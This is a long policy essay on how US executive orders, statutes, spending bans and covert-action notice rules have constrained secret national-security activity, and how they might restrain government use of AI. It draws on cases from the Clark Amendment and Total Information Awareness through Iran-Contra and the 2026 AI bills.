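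In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Michael Horowitz separately assessed the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Horowitz, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon under Biden, found "more continuity than change". He pointed out that experts from both parties have long wanted humans in the chain of command to answer for military AI, and that NSM-25 took the same approach. His doubts were about whether this White House would carry out what it had signed.

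The memorandum can also be read as a turn towards caution. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, compared it with Trump's own 2025 AI policy, which had treated most restrictions as obstacles in a race with China. By comparison, the memorandum's testing requirements and ban on unlawful surveillance look like new restraints.

EPIC and Horowitz disagree less than their conclusions suggest. EPIC counted specific limits, most of which are gone, while Horowitz looked at who is responsible for AI, which is similar in both memoranda. The loss of specific limits matters more to anyone who has to enforce a restraint on secret use. An inspector can find out whether an agency used AI to infer people's emotions, but whether surveillance was "unauthorized" depends on whether an official approved it, and the answer may be in a classified file.

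EPIC's verdict could still prove too harsh. The memorandum ordered a new governance policy for AI in national security systems that would match the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. Those rules also single out high-impact uses, so the new policy could restore some of what the framework required. The policy was due by 3 September 2026, but it does not appear to have been made public by early December.

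Meanwhile, individual agencies were revising their own rules. In September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security changed its AI directive, which dated from 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The new version still forbids officials to rely solely on AI output for arrests and searches, but it allows the department's chief AI officer to waive any requirement, including the prohibitions. The directive also applies to the department's intelligence units.

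The waiver can't override law or governmentwide policy. While the framework was in force, its bans would have limited what the official could waive in national security systems. So repealing a higher-level rule can weaken lower-level rules that remain in force.

### The missing annex and the weapons directive

NSPM-11 also ordered a new classified annex and a revised Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, both due by 3 September. In June, Small Wars Journal (2026) listed the annex among the documents still to come. There appears to be no public confirmation that the White House has issued it, but officials could have done so without announcing it. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026. This is stronger evidence that the revision has not been issued, because the Pentagon published the earlier versions.

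Directive 3000.09 has been one of the more durable executive instruments in this field. The Pentagon first issued it on 21 November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that it covered weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further human intervention. Trump's first administration left it in place. Biden's administration reissued it in January 2023 with what Horowitz, then the responsible official, called "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". Breaking Defense reported that he attributed the timing to a rule requiring the department to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years.

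The directive may have lasted because it forbids so little. It requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them, but it does not ban them. Commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Liang (2026) noted in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has never had a clear definition. The directive exempts cyber tools and does not bind the CIA. Most of the covert uses that worry critics of military AI would fall outside it even if every president kept it.

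Changing the review policy's definitions could matter as much as changing its requirements, because a narrower definition of an autonomous weapon would exempt some systems from review without changing the review itself. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the terms rather than starting again. A Senate committee has proposed writing the review process into law, but the defence bill that would do so was still unresolved in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

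While the revision is pending, the Pentagon has been changing related policies. In April 2026 it approved a new doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets but did not announce it. The document is unclassified, but the public can see only an outdated 2018 edition. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV, reported that the new doctrine describes a future shift from systems in which humans initiate actions to ones in which AI initiates them and humans monitor it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That may well be true of current systems and would not contradict the disputed chapter, which concerns the future.

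The department is also building an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial operations. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but the memo's signatories wrote that the defence secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not pass legislation. The command could therefore start work before the Pentagon finishes the rules for its weapons.

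Executive rules also weaken through neglect. A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six principles for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring, and no public order appears to have withdrawn it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. But four said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. Some projects were still at an early stage, which may explain part of the gap.

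Staffing probably explains more of the Pentagon's failure to consistently follow its AI principles. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) described a division that helps teach the principles and had permission to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three posts, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. An administration can weaken a rule it dislikes without repealing it, by not hiring the people who carry it out.

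### Departing from an order in secret

Earlier Justice Department advice held that a presidential decision takes effect whatever document it appears in, but left open whether a president could secretly depart from a published order. On 7 December 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a member of the Senate intelligence committee, disclosed that the department had already concluded that a president could. He had read secret legal opinions on surveillance, taken notes and persuaded the government to declassify several sentences. According to the declassified text, a president who departs from an executive order need not issue a new one, and does not violate the existing order but "has instead modified or waived it".

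The reasoning is that an executive order draws its force from the president's authority over the executive branch, and so does the president's later approval of an operation that conflicts with the order. The later decision prevails, just as a manager's new instruction replaces an old one. On this view, a president cannot break an executive order, because any departure the president approves counts as an exception to it.

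Whitehouse was worried about Americans abroad. Congress had just loosened the law on foreign surveillance, and one of their main remaining protections was in Executive Order 12333, which also contains the assassination ban. The order required the attorney general to find probable cause that an American was an agent of a foreign power before the government used certain surveillance methods. If a president could waive that requirement in secret, Americans abroad could learn little from the published order about whether the government was listening.

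A possible reply comes from *United States v. Nixon*, the 1974 Watergate tapes case. The Supreme Court held that the executive had to obey a regulation protecting the special prosecutor while it remained in force. Nixon's administration could have amended or revoked the regulation but had not. By analogy, a president should have to change an order before acting against it. The analogy is imperfect because the attorney general had issued that regulation under powers Congress had granted by statute. The assassination ban and NSPM-11 are closer to a president's instructions to subordinates, which a president can normally change at will.

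The president's power to make exceptions therefore seems fairly secure, but the secrecy is harder to defend. Federal law requires the government to publish executive orders of general effect, but exempts those that apply only to federal agencies and their staff. In 2008 Whitehouse and Senator Russ Feingold proposed a bill, which did not pass, that would have made presidents give public notice within 30 days of waiving or changing a published order. Classified details would have gone to Congress.

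The theory protects only departures that the president has approved. A CIA officer who lets an AI agent read Americans' messages in breach of NSPM-11 cannot claim that the president must have waived the rule. In the toxin case, nobody found a presidential exception for the chemist to rely on. Inspectors looking into a suspected breach should therefore ask for the waiver, with its date and signature. If the agency cannot produce one, someone probably broke the order.

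The disclosed theory also limits what careful drafting can achieve. A president could promise in an AI order to tell Congress about every exception, but a successor could waive that promise along with the rest of the order.

### The case for leaving successors free

There is a good democratic argument for letting presidents reverse their predecessors' orders. Voters choose a president partly to change what the last one did. If a president could bind successors by signing an order, a party that lost an election could keep its policies in force without ever having won a vote in Congress for them. The Supreme Court made a related point in 2010, in a case about whether officials could be shielded from dismissal. It held that a president may accept limits on dealings with subordinates but cannot "bind his successors by diminishing their powers".

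Biden issued NSM-25, for example, less than two weeks before an election that his party lost. Congress had not voted on the framework's prohibitions. Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's AI policy, and he had as much authority to sign the new memorandum as Biden had to sign the old one, whatever the new one's merits. Those who wanted the prohibitions to last needed to persuade Congress to enact them.

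Reversibility also helps a government correct its mistakes. A president who signs a rule on AI in 2026 has to guess what models will be able to do in 2029. The rule may block useful defensive work or miss a danger that nobody foresaw. A new president can also use this freedom to tighten limits. Biden could tighten the drone rules because Trump's looser rules of 2017 did not bind him.

The democratic argument works best for changes that voters can see. When Trump replaced NSM-25, he published the new memorandum, and groups such as EPIC could read and criticise it within days. A secret exception for strikes in Pakistan or a hidden waiver of a surveillance rule gives voters nothing to judge. They may re-elect a president because of a limit that no longer applies. The argument therefore supports a right to change policy, but gives little support to changing it secretly while leaving the text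 as it was.

Even when a president reverses an order openly, voters have to judge the rule without seeing the operations it governs. Defenders of executive freedom can argue that some details must stay secret, because a foreign government that knew exactly what American AI agents may not do could exploit the limits. That is a reason to keep certain rules classified and give them to the intelligence committees instead, but it does not justify leaving a misleading public version in place.

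Foreign governments have a different complaint, because American voters' right to change course does not benefit a rival deciding whether to limit its own AI operations. Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, argued in his half of the piece with Horowitz that Congress should set the limits and write the memorandum's main elements into law. He thought this would turn a posture into a credible commitment.

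An order can still be worth signing because it can take effect the same day and binds every official below the president until the president decides otherwise. To make the order harder to depart from quietly, a president could publish it, define its main terms and list banned uses specifically enough that an inspector could check for them. The order could also require that any exception be put in writing and copied to the agency's inspector general. A successor could cancel all of this, but until then an officer given an instruction that contradicted the published rule would have grounds to ask for a written exception.

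## Writing the restraint into statute and spending law

An act of Congress avoids the main weakness of an executive order, which is that a president can cancel it alone. Repealing an act takes a majority in the House and usually 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, since 41 senators can block most bills. The same vote requirements make a restraint hard to enact, especially when the president opposes it and may veto it.

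A statute can also put the officials who carry out an operation at legal risk. The Justice Department treats a president's departure from an executive order as a waiver, but no president can waive a statute, even by signing a finding. An officer who commits a crime on the president's instructions can still go to prison. Many limits on secret activity carry no penalty of their own, but an official who spends money that Congress has withheld may violate the Antideficiency Act, which allows up to two years in prison for a knowing and wilful violation.

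Nobody is known to have been convicted under that act, and presidents can pardon their officials, as George H. W. Bush pardoned six people over the Iran-Contra affair. The legal risk seems to work mostly by making officers ask for written advice before they act.

### Interrogation

In 2005 Senator John McCain, whom North Vietnamese captors had tortured, proposed two rules on the treatment of prisoners. The Senate backed him 90 to 9, and the rules became the core of the Detainee Treatment Act that December. One limited the interrogation of prisoners in Defense Department custody to techniques listed in the Army's field manual. The other banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody anywhere.

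Only the second rule applied to the CIA, which ran its own secret prisons. That rule named no techniques and defined cruelty by constitutional standards that courts apply case by case, which left the agency's lawyers ample room to dispute what it prohibited.

The law worked at first. The CIA's director, Porter Goss, suspended harsh interrogations that same month because his officers no longer had clear legal protection. But in July 2007 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that six techniques, including slaps and prolonged sleep deprivation, met the new standard, and President George W. Bush signed an order that let the programme resume. The CIA then kept a prisoner, Muhammad Rahim, awake for more than five days at a stretch, according to the Senate intelligence committee's 2014 report on the programme. Congress passed a bill in 2008 to hold the CIA to the field manual too, but Bush vetoed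 it.

President Obama imposed the same rule by executive order two days after taking office. For almost seven years, the limit on the CIA depended on that order, which his successor could have revoked at once. Congress put the limit into law in November 2015, in the defence authorisation act for 2016, after the Senate voted 78 to 21 for an amendment by McCain and Dianne Feinstein. The act requires every agency to follow the manual when it detains someone in an armed conflict, but exempts law enforcement agencies such as the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI).

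The change of president in 2017 tested the law. Donald Trump had promised during his campaign to bring back waterboarding and worse. Within a week of his inauguration, newspapers published a draft order that would have revoked Obama's and started a review of whether to reopen the CIA's prisons. McCain replied that the president could sign whatever orders he liked, but the law would still apply. The White House disowned the draft, and Trump said he would defer to his defence secretary, James Mattis, who opposed torture. No such order followed, and no evidence has emerged that the CIA resumed the old techniques.

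The statute probably helped, because revoking Obama's order would no longer have freed the CIA to use them. But there were other obstacles. Mattis opposed the idea, and CIA officers had spent years under criminal investigation for the earlier programme. A president who cared more about the issue, with a defence secretary who agreed, would have been a harder test of the statute.

The 2015 law also left some room for harsh interrogation to continue elsewhere, because it doesn't govern foreign governments that hold prisoners themselves. In June 2017 the Associated Press reported that the United Arab Emirates and its allies were torturing detainees in secret prisons in Yemen, and that American forces had questioned some of the detainees. The Pentagon denied knowing of any abuse. An AI restraint would face the same problem if an ally ran the hacking agent and shared the results.

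The field manual approach is worth copying. The Pentagon can revise the manual, but it must publish changes 30 days before they take effect. Congress could similarly limit agencies to the uses of AI on a published list. Officials could then update the list as models improved, but no president could change it secretly.

### The Clark Amendment

In July 1975 President Ford approved covert aid to two of the movements fighting for control of Angola, which was about to become independent from Portugal. The Soviet Union and Cuba backed a third. After the press exposed the operation, Congress cut off its funding through an amendment to that year's defence spending bill. Senator Dick Clark wanted a more lasting ban, and his version became law in June 1976.

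The Clark Amendment barred every agency from providing assistance "of any kind" that had the purpose or effect of helping anyone conduct military or paramilitary operations in Angola, unless Congress expressly authorised it in a later law. Because the ban covered effects as well as purposes, officials could not avoid it by relabelling the aid.

The Clark Amendment outlasted two changes of president. In 1978 the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, reportedly asked Clark about sending arms through another country to UNITA, one of the movements Ford had aided. Clark objected, and the plan seems to have gone no further. President Reagan asked for repeal soon after taking office in 1981. The Senate agreed but the House did not, and the amendment was not repealed until August 1985. By that November Reagan had signed a finding for covert aid to UNITA, reportedly worth about $15 million in the first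 year. Anti-aircraft missiles followed in 1986.

The statute delayed Reagan's aid by more than four years, even though he was determined to send it, whereas Trump began loosening Obama's drone rules within months of taking office. The statute could not prevent the aid after Congress repealed it, and Reagan then acted quickly, which suggests that the law had been the main thing stopping him.

In the meantime, South Africa supplied UNITA with weapons and fought alongside it. In 1987 an American businessman, Sam Bamieh, told a House subcommittee that Saudi Arabia, with encouragement from Washington, had paid to train UNITA's fighters in Morocco. Nobody has confirmed his account. If it was true, American officials may have got around the ban by having Saudi Arabia pay.

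The ban also covered only one country, so it did not stop the CIA from running large covert programmes in Afghanistan and Central America in the early 1980s. A similar law against AI sabotage in Iran, for example, would leave the government able to use the same agent anywhere else. But a narrow ban may be easier to pass, and it leaves less room for dispute about which operations it covers.

### Total Information Awareness

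The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started Total Information Awareness in 2002 under John Poindexter, a retired admiral. The programme aimed to find terrorists by searching large collections of records, such as travel bookings and purchases, for suspicious patterns. Critics from both parties saw it as a system for watching ordinary Americans. In February 2003 Congress barred its use against Americans without specific authorisation. DARPA renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness, but this did little to reduce the criticism.

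That September Congress went further and, in section 8131 of the defence spending act for 2004, barred the use of money from "this or any other Act" for the programme. But the same section exempted certain data-analysis tools, described in a classified annex, for foreign counterterrorism intelligence. Agencies could deploy those tools in military operations abroad, or in intelligence work done wholly overseas or wholly against non-US citizens.

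In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two of the programme's most important components had been renamed Basketball and Topsail and moved to a research group at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. When Senator Ron Wyden asked at a public hearing whether parts of the programme had survived elsewhere, General Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA, offered to answer in closed session.

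If Harris was right, the move may have been legal. The members of Congress who wrote the annex had exempted some of the tools and could have known where those tools would go. Most of the public did not know this and reasonably thought that Congress had ended the programme. The move also involved no change of president, since Bush was in office throughout.

The law's weakness was that it mainly targeted a named programme. Closing the DARPA office did not destroy its software or dismiss its contractors, and an agency can move an AI model between offices even more easily, by copying it. A stronger law would have restricted the activity itself, such as searching the private records of people not suspected of anything, and made public at least an outline of every exception.

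### Comparing bans, spending limits, reports and expiry dates

Congress banned cruel treatment and aid to Angola's fighters outright, and it barred spending on Total Information Awareness. It can also require reports or set an end date for a power or duty.

| Form | What it does | What a new president can do | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ban | Forbids the conduct, whoever pays for it | Seek repeal, or a narrower reading | Lawyers redefine the conduct |
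| Spending ban | Denies money to an activity | Seek repeal; if the ban is annual, wait for it to lapse | The activity gets a new name or another source of money |
| Reporting duty | Lets the activity go ahead but informs Congress | Go ahead and report as little as possible | Members may be unable to object in public |
| Sunset clause | Ends a power or a duty on a set date | Ask for renewal of a power, or wait for a duty to end | Congress renews by habit, or forgets |

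A spending ban often lasts only a year, but Congress can renew it in the defence legislation it passes every year, which presidents are reluctant to veto. Since 2011 Congress has repeatedly renewed a ban on using defence funds to bring prisoners from Guantánamo Bay to the United States. Obama and Biden both wanted to close the prison, but neither managed it. The ban worked partly because people would notice if a prisoner were moved to an American jail, whereas an agency can much more easily hide a change in how it uses a model.

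A reporting duty is usually easier to pass than a ban, since it forbids nothing, but Congress needs some way to punish an agency that ignores it. In December 2025 Congress withheld a quarter of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. Withholding money for something officials want is more practical than threatening to prosecute them.

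The effect of a sunset clause depends on whether it applies to a power or a restraint. When Congress gives a secret power an end date, a new president has to ask for it again. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, under which the NSA secretly collected records of Americans' phone calls, was due to expire in 2015. That deadline helped reformers pass a law ending the bulk collection, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. If a restraint has an end date, a president who dislikes it only has to wait for it to expire.

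For AI, the best approach would probably be to ban a few clearly described uses permanently and to permit other risky uses only for a set period, unless Congress renews the permission. Spending law could then enforce both. But a busy or deadlocked Congress might fail to renew a useful permission, and agencies would lose a tool that nobody had decided to take away.

### The president's constitutional objections

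When Bush signed the Detainee Treatment Act, he attached a signing statement, a document in which a president comments on a new law. He wrote that the executive branch would interpret the act consistently with his authority to supervise "the unitary executive branch" and his authority as commander in chief. Many readers took this to mean that he might disregard the ban if he thought it interfered with fighting a war.

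Such statements rest on the argument that the Constitution gives one person command of the armed forces so that someone can act quickly and secretly. Congress can declare war and pay for it, but it cannot direct a battle. On this view, some limits on secret operations amount to giving orders in the field. The Office of Legal Counsel's 2002 opinion on torture took an extreme version of this position, suggesting that the ban on torture could not constitutionally apply to interrogations that the president ordered in wartime. The office withdrew the opinion in 2004.

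The main reply is that the Constitution also gives Congress power over military spending and over rules for "the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". In 1804 the Supreme Court held a navy captain liable for seizing a ship on the president's instructions, because Congress had authorised only a narrower kind of seizure. In the steel seizure case of 1952, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he defies Congress. David Barron and Martin Lederman, two law professors who later worked in the Office of Legal Counsel, found in a 2008 historical survey that presidents had rarely claimed a right to ignore wartime statutes before the middle of the twentieth century.

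Presidents sometimes win legal disputes with Congress. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a law on how passports should record births in Jerusalem, holding that the president alone has the power to recognise foreign governments. An AI law would be most vulnerable to a similar challenge if it tried to approve or forbid individual operations in an ongoing war. Congress has a stronger legal position when it decides which systems the government may buy, what tests they must pass and which uses to prohibit in general.

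Courts seldom settle disputes over secret activity, because the people affected don't know about it and judges usually turn away individual members of Congress who sue. In 2014 Obama exchanged five Taliban prisoners for a captured American soldier without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. His administration argued that waiting could have endangered the soldier's life and that applying the law would have interfered with the president's constitutional duties. The Government Accountability Office concluded that the Pentagon had broken both the notice law and the Antideficiency Act, but nobody went to court over it.

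In a piece written with Nguyen, Horowitz described a growing worry that some officials in the Trump administration would not consider themselves bound by laws that Congress passes. He thought this was a reason for Congress to watch the use of AI in national security more closely. Nguyen noted that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had left open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful use. If Congress does not define the term, an agency's own lawyers will usually decide first.

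### The AI bills of 2026

Congress considered several limits on government AI in 2026, but none of the three main bills appears to have become law by early December. Two deal with military and intelligence AI in general, and the third is the annual defence authorisation act.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the strictest bill, S. 4656, on 2 June. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would bind only the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An official at or above the level of under secretary, or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would have to approve each "high-consequence" application of AI in writing before the military used it in operations. The list of such applications includes support for lethal targeting and for cyber operations likely to have effects outside the department's systems, and it makes no exception for classified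 work.

This rule would cover a military agent sent to stop a foreign port's cranes. The department would also have to notify the armed services committees 15 days in advance, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. But it would have to give notice only for the first use of each category of application, so once the committees had heard about hacking agents, the military might not have to tell them about the next one. Approvals have no general expiry date, so a new president would inherit them. The list does not include false personas aimed at foreigners unless the defence secretary adds them.

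Section 6 of Gillibrand's bill would flatly ban the Defense Department from using AI to select targets for nuclear weapons or to launch them. It would also ban the department from using AI to track Americans inside the country, map their contacts, give them threat scores or keep dossiers on them, with exceptions such as countering a specific and credible threat to its own staff or facilities. The second ban is the clearest proposed statutory limit on analyzing purchased data, and it would still have applied to Total Information Awareness after the program moved to the NSA. But it would not stop the CIA or the FBI from doing the same work, and it would not protect Americans abroad.

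One of the bans needs redrafting because a government lawyer could exploit a gap in its wording. It forbids the department to use AI "solely on the basis of" activity that the First Amendment protects, but does not specify what the AI would be used to do. The drafters presumably meant to stop the department from targeting people for their speech.

Section 6 would also ban most autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive on such weapons exempts cyber tools, but the bill does not, so a hacking agent that picks its own targets might count as an autonomous weapon. However, the bill doesn't define "weapon system", and the Pentagon would surely argue that software is not a weapon.

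Under Gillibrand's bill, the secretary could ask Congress to approve a particular autonomous weapon, with the details in a classified annex. Congress would vote under fast-track rules, and any approval would lapse after three years. A new president who wanted to keep the weapon would therefore have to ask again before the end of a first term. A secret weapon would be awkward to approve, because the bill requires a public resolution "specifically naming the system" but prescribes wording that gives only the date of the request. The bill sets no penalty for breaking any of these rules.

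The intelligence committee's bill, S. 4615, has fewer prohibitions but would apply to the CIA. Section 705 of the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would require the Director of National Intelligence to report twice a year on any "novel" use of AI that an agency is considering for the following year. The term covers capabilities missing from the agency's existing inventory, uses that break a restriction in that inventory, and "high-impact" uses as executive policy defines them.

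The second category could expose some secret exceptions before they happened, which a president's own order cannot guarantee. The third depends on a definition that a new administration can rewrite. The reports would be classified, and an agency could go ahead even if the committees objected. The duty would end on 1 October 2032, a few months before the January 2033 inauguration.

Two other sections would affect secret work. One would require labels on AI-generated material in intelligence that could inform lethal strikes, showing which model the agency used and for what. The other would give the director up to a year to review how AI agents gain access to intelligence. Until the review was finished, the director could not let outside departments use that intelligence in their own agents. Afterwards, the director would have to consider requiring agencies to log everything an agent does to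 their information. Such a log would be very useful to an inspector, but the director could decide against requiring it.

The third bill has the best chance of passing because Congress enacts a defence authorisation act every year. Congress has also attached the intelligence bill to it, as it did for 2025. Liang reported that the Senate committee's version for 2027 would write the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons into law and require systems to let operators intervene and to keep records of how they selected targets. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Senator Mark Kelly's provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

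The committee's text also bans AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from choosing nuclear targets. Liang found it less specific about domestic surveillance than the rival Democratic proposals. It also urges the department to "maximize uses" of AI. The office that would test these systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, so it might lack the staff to apply even a good rule. The House version focuses on AI faults and the speed of deployment. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that it would create a programme for reporting AI incidents, and MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the House committee's draft included a framework for deploying models faster.

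The bill has moved slowly. The Senate committee approved its version by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debate, short of the 60 votes needed. Democrats objected to the cost and to Trump's military actions involving Iran. The House passed its own version on 22 July. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still trying to add limits on chip exports to the final bill.

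All three bills will die if Congress does not pass them before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House, by the count of Lau and colleagues. They will be able to start investigations, but they will need Republican votes to pass most laws through the Senate or to override a veto. A separate bill like Gillibrand's would probably need Trump's signature. If the Senate committee's milder text fails in this defence act, it has a better chance in the next one, because the committee's Republican majority has already accepted it.

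## Requiring approval and notice for each operation

Even a strict statute would leave many secret uses of AI lawful, and someone would still have to decide on each one. Federal law already requires the president to approve each covert action in a written finding and tell Congress about it. These duties are in a statute, so they bind a new president from the first day. But they are only procedural, and a president can follow them all and still approve a reckless operation.

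### From proposal to finding

The early stages are the least regulated. The CIA usually drafts the proposal, often at the White House's request. Under Executive Order 12333, the National Security Council, the president's forum of senior security officials, must then send the president a recommendation that includes any dissents. Lawyers from the CIA, the White House and several departments normally review the draft. Section 3093 requires none of this, so a new president can rearrange the review or skip it. The intelligence committees can check the legal work later, because agencies must generally give them the legal basis for a covert action when they ask.

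Under the U.S. Code, the finding in which the president approves a covert operation must name every agency that will fund the operation or take a significant part in it. It must also state whether any outsider, such as a foreign government, will do so. Government contractors don't count as outsiders, so the president can approve an operation that uses a contractor's AI model without naming the contractor.

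A finding cannot authorise something that has already happened. In an emergency the president can decide before a written finding is ready, but someone must record the decision at the time, and the finding must be written within 48 hours. Summaries of the law often get this deadline wrong. Patell and Guest, for example, treat the 48 hours as a time limit for notifying Congress, but the statute sets no limit in hours for that.

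### Notice to Congress

| Situation | Who must receive notice | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finding | Both intelligence committees, in writing | As soon as possible after approval, and before the operation begins |
| Finding restricted for "extraordinary circumstances" | The Gang of Eight | The same |
| No advance notice at all | Both intelligence committees | "In a timely fashion", with reasons for the delay |
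| Finding still restricted | All committee members; or the Gang of Eight, with new reasons for the restriction | Within 180 days, then every 180 days |
| Significant change to an approved operation | Both committees, or the Gang of Eight if the president restricts access | On the same terms as a new finding |

The president must notify Congress of covert actions but does not need its approval to start them. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* traces this to a clarifying clause that Senator Howard Baker secured in 1980. Initial funding usually comes from a CIA reserve that Congress fills each year, so an operation can begin without a specific vote. The congressional committees have more power if the operation needs funds in a later year.

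Espionage needs no finding and has a looser reporting rule. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, agencies must report significant planned activities in writing. DeVine adds that agencies generally have 14 days to report an activity once they decide it is significant enough.

### Narrowing or delaying notice

The Gang of Eight consists of the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees, plus the party leaders in each chamber. A president who tells only these eight must give them written reasons. Since 2010 the president has also had to tell the other committee members that a restricted finding exists and describe it in general terms.

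A president can also give Congress no advance notice and inform the full intelligence committees afterwards "in a timely fashion". Congress and the executive branch have never agreed on what this phrase means. President George H. W. Bush told Congress he expected to give notice within a few days, but he claimed a constitutional right to wait longer. In 1991 the legislators who wrote the current law endorsed the "few days" reading, while conceding that they could not rule out such a claim by statute. The Congressional Research Service notes that a president who skips advance notice appears to lose the option of telling only the Gang of Eight.

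Every 180 days, the president must either open a restricted finding to every member of the committees or explain why it has to stay restricted. This rule is supposed to stop a restriction from becoming permanent, but the law sets no limit on renewals. A president could keep an operation restricted for a whole four-year term by sending eight explanations to the Gang of Eight, who already know about the operation. The excluded committee members have no right to see the explanations.

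### From plausible denial to the first laws

Before 1974, officials often did not record a president's approval of covert action, so that he could plausibly deny knowing about it. The Church Committee found no document in which Eisenhower or Kennedy ordered an assassination, although CIA officers believed they were carrying out the wishes of the "highest levels" of government. Presidents could also bypass their own review procedures. The Church Committee's *Covert Action* describes how Nixon told CIA officials not to consult the 40 Committee, the interagency group that reviewed such operations, about a plot in Chile that led to the death of the army's commander, René Schneider.

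Congress seldom asked questions. *The Agency and the Hill*, an official CIA history of the agency's relations with Congress, quotes Senator John Stennis as saying in 1971 that if you have an intelligence agency, you have to "shut your eyes some and take what is coming". The Church Committee later counted more than 900 major covert projects and several thousand smaller ones between 1961 and 1975, three-quarters of which nobody outside the agency had reviewed.

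In 1974 a congressman told the press about secret testimony that the CIA had tried to keep Salvador Allende from becoming Chile's president. Congress responded that December with the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which barred the CIA from spending money on a covert operation unless the president found the operation important to national security and gave "timely" notice to the appropriate committees. Because presidents had to make this decision themselves, they could no longer so easily claim ignorance.

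At first six committees received notice, and the two new intelligence committees later raised the number to eight. But a former Senate staff director recalled that the briefings were oral and often cursory, and that the few people who attended could not tell their colleagues. CIA deputy director Frank Carlucci, however, complained to the House intelligence committee in 1978 that the law had left covert action "moribund" because even minor operations needed a finding.

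The committees agreed to let presidents sign "general" findings for routine, low-risk work, such as propaganda against communism, and to reserve specific findings for riskier operations. If a president signed a general finding for online propaganda today, the CIA might create set after set of AI-run personas without a new presidential decision.

The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 cut the list of committees to be notified to the two intelligence committees and created the Gang of Eight. Earlier that year, President Carter had concealed two rescue operations in Iran from Congress until they were over. In one, CIA officers posing as a film crew got six American diplomats out of Tehran. The other was the failed attempt to free the embassy hostages. Most committee members accepted Carter's reasons, but Senator Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that a future president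 could tell a smaller group so that at least someone in Congress would know. Congress intended the Gang of Eight for rare cases like these.

### Iran-Contra and the 1991 reforms

In December 1981 President Reagan signed a finding that authorized training for Nicaraguan exiles, who became known as the Contras. The stated aim was to stop Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government from arming rebels in El Salvador, but the Contras clearly wanted to overthrow that government. A year later the House voted 411 to 0 for an amendment by Edward Boland, the chair of its intelligence committee, that barred aid "for the purpose of overthrowing the government of Nicaragua". Reagan signed it, but the administration continued the aid on the grounds that the aid had a different purpose.

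In 1983 the Senate committee refused to support more money until Reagan signed a clearer finding, and Congress capped the programme at $24 million. Early in 1984 the CIA had mines laid in Nicaraguan harbours. Its director, William Casey, had mentioned this twice in committee hearings, but a newspaper report of the mining still surprised the chairman, Barry Goldwater. Most of the committee considered the mining virtually an act of war and thought it deserved more than a passing mention. Casey apologised and agreed to new reporting arrangements. Congress later passed a law requiring notice of significant changes, and since 2010 the notice has had to be in writing.

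A second Boland Amendment, in October 1984, cut off support for the Contras by the CIA, the Defense Department and any other agency "engaged in intelligence activities". Unlike the first, it covered spending that had the effect of helping the Contras as well as spending meant to help them. But staff of the National Security Council had already begun raising money from foreign governments and private donors. In 1985 they also became involved in selling arms to Iran to free American hostages in Lebanon, and later used some of the profits to supply the Contras. Defenders of the scheme argued that the council's staff were not an intelligence agency and that the donated money did not come from Congress.

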